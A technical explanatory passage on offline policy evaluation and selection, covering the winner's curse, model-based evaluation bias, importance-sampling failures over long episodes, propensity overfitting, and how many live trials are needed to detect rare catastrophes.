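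Managers often want evidence that a new policy is better than the current one before they adopt it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, take this later test into account when choosing the policy. Their method considers both the expected gain and the expected z-score:

z = estimated gain / standard error of the gain

A gain of 2 with a standard error of 1.5 has a z-score of 1.3. A gain of 1 with a standard error of 0.4 has a z-score of 2.5 and is much more likely to pass a significance test. Ben-Haim uses the same ratio for ranking, with the current policy's value as the minimum acceptable level. The method finds the policies for which any alternative with a higher gain has a lower z-score, and vice versa, and the user chooses among them.

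Bastani and colleagues used data from a trial of 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They predicted who would respond to which message using about 475,000 patients, then evaluated the resulting policies on another 203,000. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the best predicted effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the separate patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

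A policy from the new method also had an estimated increase of about 3.5%, but this increase was significant at the 95% level. The policy assigned messages partly at random, which kept it closer to the original trial and made its effect easier to measure. An even more cautious policy had about half the gain, significant at the 99% level. The model's predictions for the new method's policies were also much too optimistic.

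In this test, then, the method found a gain that was easier to demonstrate but no larger. The two cautious policies also seem to have been chosen after a whole range had been evaluated on the test patients, which makes their significance less convincing than if each had been chosen beforehand. The trial concerned single messages, with no long sequence of decisions and no catastrophe.

### Caution about the model and aversion to risk

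A penalty for parametric uncertainty is different from a dislike of internal variance, the chance variation between runs.

Suppose engineers know for certain that the risk on the short route is 2%. The route is then worth 0.847 on average, more than the detour's 0.817. Because the model is known, the short route has the higher quantile score at any ξ. The result of a single run still has a standard deviation of 0.40. Someone who subtracts one standard deviation from the short route's average gets 0.45 and takes the detour.

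Either choice can be reasonable. A firm with thousands of small, separate decisions can mostly ignore the variation in single outcomes, but the owner of one turbine may accept a lower average outcome to avoid losing the turbine.

Both penalties can also use the variance of outcomes. The 2025 review's formula includes it because an average is harder to estimate when outcomes vary more. The formula divides the variance by the number of records, so its penalty disappears as data accumulate, whereas a penalty on the variability itself remains.

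Risk aversion does not correct for a catastrophe that is missing from the data, because an estimated model with no falls also predicts no variation from falls. With plain counting, ten visits without a fall give the short route an estimated value of 0.904 and an estimated outcome variance of zero, so even an extremely risk-averse analyst would choose it.

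## Checking with separate data, other estimators or a few real trials

Penalties for uncertainty adjust an estimate but add no evidence about the policy. An analyst can get more evidence by estimating the policy's value again from records that weren't used to choose it, by using an estimator that doesn't require a model, or by running the policy a few times.

### What a second batch can correct

In the earlier example of five dangerous policies with ten records each, every policy was worth 6.90, but the highest estimate averaged 18.46. If the analyst collects ten new records of the selected policy and estimates its value again, the new estimate averages 10.65. This removes the 7.80 of overestimation that came from picking the highest estimate, because the new records had no influence on the choice. The other 3.76 remains, because a new batch of ten is just as likely to contain no catastrophe.

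The same problem affects the choice between the short route and the detour, where the short route carries a 5% chance of a fall and each batch has ten visits. If an analyst chooses the short route because the first batch shows no falls, a second batch will also show none 60% of the time. It will then give the same inflated estimate, and the analyst may take the agreement as confirmation. Both batches show no falls 36% of the time, the same as a single batch of twenty visits. Splitting the records in two therefore catches no more hidden hazards than using them all at once.

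Separate records also stop being separate once they influence a choice. Tang and Wiens, for example, use the second part of their data to pick the winner, so its estimate there is again too high on average. An honest figure for the winner needs a third part. (The mail-order study avoided this problem because it evaluated only one optimized policy on each validation sample.)

### Model errors that come back in new data

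Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that separate data may not even remove the error from selection. They are concerned with model-based evaluation, which uses a fitted model to predict the results of actions that nobody took. If Q̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a for a person with characteristics x, and Q(x, a) is the true expected outcome, then on average

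estimated value = true value + mean of [Q̂(x, π(x)) − Q(x, π(x))]

The last term is the model's mean error on the actions the policy chooses. If the errors are random, a model fitted to new data makes different ones, which average zero for a policy chosen earlier. Systematic errors recur in the new model for the same actions, and the search has already shifted the policy towards those actions.

One of the paper's examples has unlimited data with randomly assigned treatment. Doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin leaves only 4% of the variance in outcomes unexplained. Its highest prediction is 0.995, at a dose of 1, so that dose would be chosen, but the true outcome there is 0. Any second sample gives the same line and the same wrong prediction.

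A more flexible model could represent the drop, but flexible models need regularization, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise. The paper's other example shows how this penalty can cause the same problem. Suppose refugees' employment prospects equal b times some characteristic x, wherever they live, and nearly all the recorded refugees went to location B. It is then impossible to tell from the records whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, so it assigns half of b to an effect of x everywhere and half to an extra effect in B. The model then predicts that people with negative x would do better in location A, and the policy sends them there. If x has a standard normal distribution, the predicted average gain is about 0.20b, although location makes no difference. A model fitted to new data divides b in the same way.

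With enough refugees in location A, the estimates from a model of the right form would eventually converge to the true values. The error persists in the proof because A becomes rarer as the data grow. The examples therefore show that accuracy, random assignment, a suitable model and separate data do not guarantee a correct estimate, but they don't show how large the error usually is.

To see how common model-based evaluation is, Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers published from 2015 to 2024. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the team read the 111 papers that looked relevant. They found 55 that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and evaluated the result on historical data. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

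Of those 53 papers, 35 evaluated the policy with exactly the same model that produced it. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Only four fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none accounted for the search. The screening covered one journal and looked for abstracts that claimed an improvement, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. A weak evaluation also doesn't mean that the policy was bad.

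### A refugee-matching simulation with no possible gain

Two earlier studies had proposed using predicted employment to improve how resettlement agencies in the United States match refugees to locations. Both used model-based evaluation and estimated employment gains of between 22% and 75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled this setting but made any gain impossible. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between them. When every location is full, swapping two refugees changes who is likely to find work but not the expected number employed.

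Each model was trained on 33,000 simulated refugees and then used to assign another 1,000 among 43 locations. With gradient-boosted trees, the method from one of the original studies, the model-based estimate was a gain of around 60%. Penalized logistic regression and a kind of random forest exaggerated less, though the ranking of the three methods changed in other versions of the simulation.

One of the original studies also checked its results with models fitted to resampled training data. In the simulation, this check did not reduce the error for logistic regression and left a large error for the boosted trees. It removed most of the error for the random forests, though not in every version. Because resampled data are not separate data, the claim that even a check with separate data fails depends on the two constructed examples.

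The simulation also included inverse probability weighting, which uses no model of employment. It counts only refugees whose proposed location matches where they actually went, and divides each outcome by the probability of that assignment. The estimates were correct on average but too variable to be useful. If all 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error would be about 35% of the true value, too large to reliably distinguish a 60% gain from no gain.

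Bastani and colleagues call this the problem of medium data. The dataset has enough records to fit a model that appears accurate, but too few for an unbiased method to detect the model's errors.

The simulation does not show that the real matching algorithms are ineffective. After receiving the criticism privately, the group behind one of them re-evaluated its results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), using inverse probability weighting and several forms of augmented weighting. The estimates were similar in size under every method and statistically significant in most cases. This is good evidence that the gains don't come only from evaluating a model with itself. However, weighting still depends on knowing how likely each assignment was, and agencies made the real assignments under various constraints.

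Augmented weighting, also called doubly robust estimation, starts with the model's estimate and corrects it with the matched records. Suppose the model predicts 50% employment under the new policy, both overall and for the refugees whose actual assignments matched the policy. If only 34% of the matched refugees found work, after weighting, the correction lowers the overall estimate by 16 percentage points, to 34%. If the assignment probabilities are right, the result is correct on average however bad the model is.

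### Reweighting whole episodes

For a policy that makes many decisions in a row, importance sampling applies the same weighting to complete episodes. Let μ be the policy that produced the records, π the candidate, and Gᵢ the return of recorded episode i. With n episodes, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight is a product over every step t of the episode. It is large if the candidate would probably have taken the recorded actions, and zero if there is any recorded action it would never have taken. The estimate is correct on average if μ is known and has some chance of taking each action that the candidate might take. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased.

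Multiplying weights over steps puts policies with long episodes at a disadvantage. Suppose the recorded policy picks between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate always takes the same action in a given state. A recorded episode of k steps matches the candidate's choices with probability 1/2ᵏ, and gets a weight of 2ᵏ if it does.

| Steps | Weight of a matching episode | Chance of no match in 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of a match |
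|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | under 0.001% | 23 |
| 5 | 32 | 4% | 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.99% | 3.1 million |

With 100 episodes, a 10-step policy therefore scores zero 91% of the time. If it always earns 2, a single matching episode gives it a score of 20.5. These rare high scores keep the average across batches correct, but an analyst with one batch will usually see a zero. A 3-step policy that always earns 1 gets a score close to 1, so the analyst will usually prefer it to the 10-step policy, which earns twice as much.

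The effect is stronger in the simplified maze, where the short route takes four steps and the detour takes eight. Suppose the batch has 1,000 attempts by an agent that picks among four directions at random. About four attempts follow the short route, but there is a 98% chance that none follows the whole detour. Importance sampling scores the short route higher about 94% of the time, although the detour is better. Discounting has almost no effect on this result. An estimated model would not need an attempt that follows the whole detour, because it can combine steps from different attempts.

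If returns are negative, the preference reverses. A policy that matches no episode in the data scores zero, which is higher than any negative score, so a policy that leads to long episodes with large penalties can rank first because the data contain nothing about it.

### Choosing the worse policy more than half the time

In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2017), Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to choose the best candidate as any other candidate. With two candidates, a fair method chooses the better one at least half the time. They show that importance sampling can be unfair in this sense even though its estimates are correct on average.

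In the simplest example, one action always earns 0.1 and another always earns 1. The recorded policy takes the worse action 90% of the time, and the candidate always takes the better one. With a single record, the candidate's estimated value is zero 90% of the time, and the recorded policy is selected instead. If the recorded policy takes the better action only 1% of the time, the candidate's estimate is zero in 61% of batches of fifty records. The candidate's true advantage is larger in this case, but there is less evidence for it.

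In another example, half of all episodes last 2 steps and half last 80, whatever the policy does. Action X earns 1 per step in the short episodes only, and action Y earns 1 per step in the long ones only. A policy that takes X 99% of the time is worth 1.39, and one that takes Y 99% of the time is worth about 39.6. The median estimates from records of random actions were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.010 for the second. Weighted importance sampling roughly doubled both estimates but still ranked the first policy higher.

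The long episodes have almost no influence on these estimates. A typical one contains about 40 of each action and has a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁶. An episode with 80 Y actions would have a weight of about 5 × 10²³ under the second policy, but would almost never occur. Each policy's estimate therefore depends on how well the policy does in the short episodes.

Importance sampling can also rank policies with quick rewards too high when all episodes are equally long. In a shorter version of the paper, Doroudi and colleagues describe a row of ten states. Going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start, while going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 each time. Over 200 steps, a policy that goes right 99% of the time earns nearly nine times as much as one that goes left 99% of the time. But with 1,000 episodes of random actions, importance sampling gave the left-going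 policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. Random actions rarely reach the last state, so most batches contain little evidence of the larger reward.

They also derive a condition that guarantees a fair choice between two policies whose values cannot be negative:

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ ≤ |V₁ − V₂| × √(2n / ln 2)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible weights, M₁ and M₂ are the largest possible values, and n is the number of episodes. Suppose the data were collected by choosing randomly between two actions, and neither policy can be worth more than 1. If the true values differ by 0.1, the condition requires about 8,900 episodes for two 3-step policies and about 145 million for two 10-step policies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a fair choice may take far fewer episodes. When the condition does not hold, the algorithm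 chooses neither policy.

For practical use, Doroudi and colleagues propose estimating the policy's value separately for each episode length and then combining the results:

V̂ = Σ Wₗ × (weighted importance sampling estimate from episodes of length l)

Wₗ is the share of episodes with length l. In the example with short and long episodes, policies do not affect episode length, so the recorded shares are correct for either policy. With 1,000 recorded episodes, this method always chose the same policy as a test that actually ran both. The two standard methods mostly chose the wrong policy once the long episodes reached 20 steps.

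If a new policy changes how long episodes last, the recorded shares of short and long episodes are wrong for that policy. A bad tutoring program may cause students to leave early, and a fall into a trap ends a run. The analyst then has to estimate the share of short episodes under the new policy. Using the recorded share would give a dangerous policy the same estimated accident rate as the policy that produced the data. Doroudi and colleagues suggest approximate weights for this case, which did well in a small test problem, but they say the weights need further work.

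### Policies that avoid the bad records

An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest reweighted score can also exploit weights of zero. Suppose doctors choose between two equally good treatments at random, and 65 of 100 patients survive. A policy could repeat the recorded treatment for every survivor and choose the other treatment for every patient who died. Each survivor then gets a weight of 2, and each patient who died gets a weight of zero. Plain importance sampling estimates the policy's survival rate at 130% and weighted importance sampling estimates it at 100%, though the true rate is still 65%.

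*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) calls this propensity overfitting. Although a policy can choose only treatments, not patients, the estimate can drop patients from the average when the policy disagrees with their doctors. The more measurements the state includes, the more easily a policy can tailor its choices to individual recorded patients.

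New patients would show that the policy in this example is overrated, because its choices for them are unrelated to their outcomes. But a policy can also exclude a whole group from the estimate by choosing a treatment that group rarely received. Suppose severely ill patients have a 95% chance of getting treatment A, and the policy gives them all B. If the second dataset has 20 such patients, there is a 36% chance that none of them received B. The weighted estimate then covers only the milder cases and looks excellent again. Liu and colleagues conclude that a validation set is generally not enough when the same kind of estimator both selects and evaluates the policy.

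Their remedy allows a policy to take only actions recorded in similar states. They tested it on a medical simulator, hospital data and control tasks, and report better results on test data than earlier methods. It should help against unfamiliar actions for the sickest patients, but it would not help beside the trap in the maze. If the batch has ten steps past the trap without a fall, that step is a recorded action, so the policy can still take it.

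### How often offline comparison picks the best candidate

A benchmark from August 2026 measures how often these methods succeed in a simpler problem. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, considers rules that rank people by how much a treatment should help them and treat a fixed share, such as the top 20%. Each person gets one decision, so there are no long products of weights. The next table shows how often two methods identified the best candidate when all candidates were evaluated on the same log, meaning the same set of recorded decisions:

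| Candidates | How the log was produced | Model-based estimate | Inverse probability weighting | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | From one candidate's scores | 68% | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | Independently of the candidates | 66% | 61% | 33% |
| 6 or 7 | From one candidate's scores | 34% | 32% | about 15% |
| 6 or 7 | Independently of the candidates | 34% | 32% | about 15% |

Both methods clearly beat a random pick, but with six or seven candidates they failed to pick the best one about two times in three. The differences between the methods are less certain, because the benchmark has only five datasets, and on three of them the ranking treated as true is itself an estimate from inverse probability weighting, which may favour that method. The model-based estimate led by a wide margin on the two datasets with known true values.

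Weighting also chose the candidate that was easiest to evaluate too often, up to 2.8 times as often as it was really the best. Li recommends comparing all candidates on one log. If each candidate has a log based on its own scores, the comparison also reflects how well each log suits its candidate.

Before trusting the weights, an analyst can calculate the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. In the benchmark, it helped identify which logs would give poor estimates, but it was nearly useless for deciding which candidate's estimate to trust within a single log, where its median rank correlation with the actual error was −0.11.

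Estimating the logging policy's probabilities reduced accuracy the most. When the probabilities were known, weighting was off by more than 10% in about 6% of cases. When a fitted model supplied them, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates barely changed. The benchmark's logging policies were hard to reconstruct, so these failure rates are probably higher than a simpler real policy would produce.

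Li also tested two ways of using separate data. Li first fitted only the outcome model in the doubly robust estimate to separate records, and learned the policy from the same records used to evaluate it. This increased the overestimation by 16% to 36% in eight test problems with known effects. An outcome model fitted to the same records fits some of the chance variation that made the policy look good, whereas a separate model leaves that variation in the correction term. When Li also learned the policy from separate records, the bias fell by 58% to 92%. However, that estimate measures how well the learning method performs, not how well the particular policy learned from all the records performs.

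The benchmark, by independent researcher Li, used artificial logs in which every action had at least a 2% chance of being taken, so it didn't test candidate policies that take actions missing from the logs. It also had no sequences of decisions and no hidden catastrophes. The success rates could easily be lower in problems with these features.

### Choosing which policies to try

When a few live trials are possible, the offline estimates can help decide where to use them. The method that Konyushkova and colleagues call active offline policy selection treats each offline estimate as one noisy measurement of a policy's value and each trial run as another. For a single policy with offline estimate ρ and N trial runs with an average return of r̄, the combined measurement is

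(ρ/σρ² + N r̄/σr²) / (1/σρ² + N/σr²)

where σρ is the typical error of an offline estimate and σr is the standard deviation of returns from single runs. As N grows, the trials outweigh the offline estimate.

Combining the batch estimate with a few real trials can quickly correct an error, as it does for the policy with a 0.1 chance of catastrophe per step. A batch without a catastrophe puts this policy's value at 20, but its true value is 6.90. The standard deviation of its single-run returns is about 4.5. If σρ is 5 and the trials happen to average 6.90, the combined measurement falls to 9.7 after three runs, which is already below the value of a safe policy worth 10, and to 8.8 after five.

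The method also uses each trial to update its estimates for similar policies. It judges similarity by how much two policies' actions differ, on average, across a sample of recorded states. A good result for one policy raises the estimates for those similar to it, so the number of trials needed depends more on how varied the candidates are than on how many there are.

To choose the next trial, the method adds a multiple of the remaining standard deviation to each policy's estimated value and runs the policy with the highest total. It then updates all the estimates and repeats. The cautious score, by contrast, subtracts the standard deviation. If trials are harmless, trying an uncertain policy makes sense, because the result will either confirm that it is good or correct the overestimate.

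Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, four tasks for a simulated robot arm and three Atari games, with up to 256 policies per task. They used fitted Q evaluation for the offline estimates. In all three groups, the method soon had lower regret than either choosing by offline estimates alone or dividing the trials evenly among the candidates. They also tested it on a real robot. The method therefore seems well suited to cases where a company can run tens of trials but not hundreds for every candidate.

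Two of its assumptions are less suitable for rare catastrophes. It uses the same σρ for every policy, which avoids treating an estimate from a clean batch as certain but ignores which policies the data cover poorly. It also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values. Two controllers may agree in every recorded state except a few beside a waterfall, where one turns back and the other goes over. The average distance between them would be tiny, so a successful trial of the first would raise the estimate for the second.

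### How many trials a rare hazard requires

If a policy passes a hazard once per run and has a 5% chance of an accident each time, an analyst needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the analyst needs 299 runs, and if it is 0.1%, 2,995. A few trials can therefore show that a policy is generally poor, but they will usually miss a rare accident. For example, if the chance of an accident is 5% per run, there is a 77% chance that five runs will all end without one.

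Fifty-nine runs without a failure rule out a failure risk above 5% with 95% confidence, but that may not be enough to choose between the policies. In the maze, it takes about 97 such runs to show with the same confidence that the short route is better than the detour.

The trials also cause the accidents they are meant to detect. If the true risk is 5% per run, 59 runs produce about three accidents on average. Stopping at the first accident reduces the average number of runs to about 19, but the chance of causing an accident is still 95%.

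Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an accident does and how often the policy will run afterwards. In the maze, a fall scores 2.85 less than a successful run, and a completely safe short route would score 0.087 more per run than the detour. It would take about 33 successful runs to make up for one fall. If the agent will make thousands of deliveries, the loss from a few trials is small by comparison. Trials are also reasonable in an online shop that tries a new policy on a small share of visitors and can withdraw it if sales fall.

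Live trials are unacceptable when an accident could kill a patient or destroy the only turbine, since later gains cannot make up for the loss. The rule for choosing the next trial is also most dangerous in these cases, because a policy that leads to a catastrophe not seen in the batch has an inflated estimate and is likely to be tried early. The operator would have to exclude policies that might be dangerous before the trials begin, using knowledge that the batch does not contain.

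If an accident requires several mistakes in a row, an operator may be able to stop each trial after the first mistake. Suppose a fall requires two slips, each with probability 0.22, for a total risk of about 5%. Thirteen runs have a 96% chance of including at least one first slip, and none of them needs to end in a fall. The operator must still estimate the probability of the second slip from another source, such as a simulator or similar machines.
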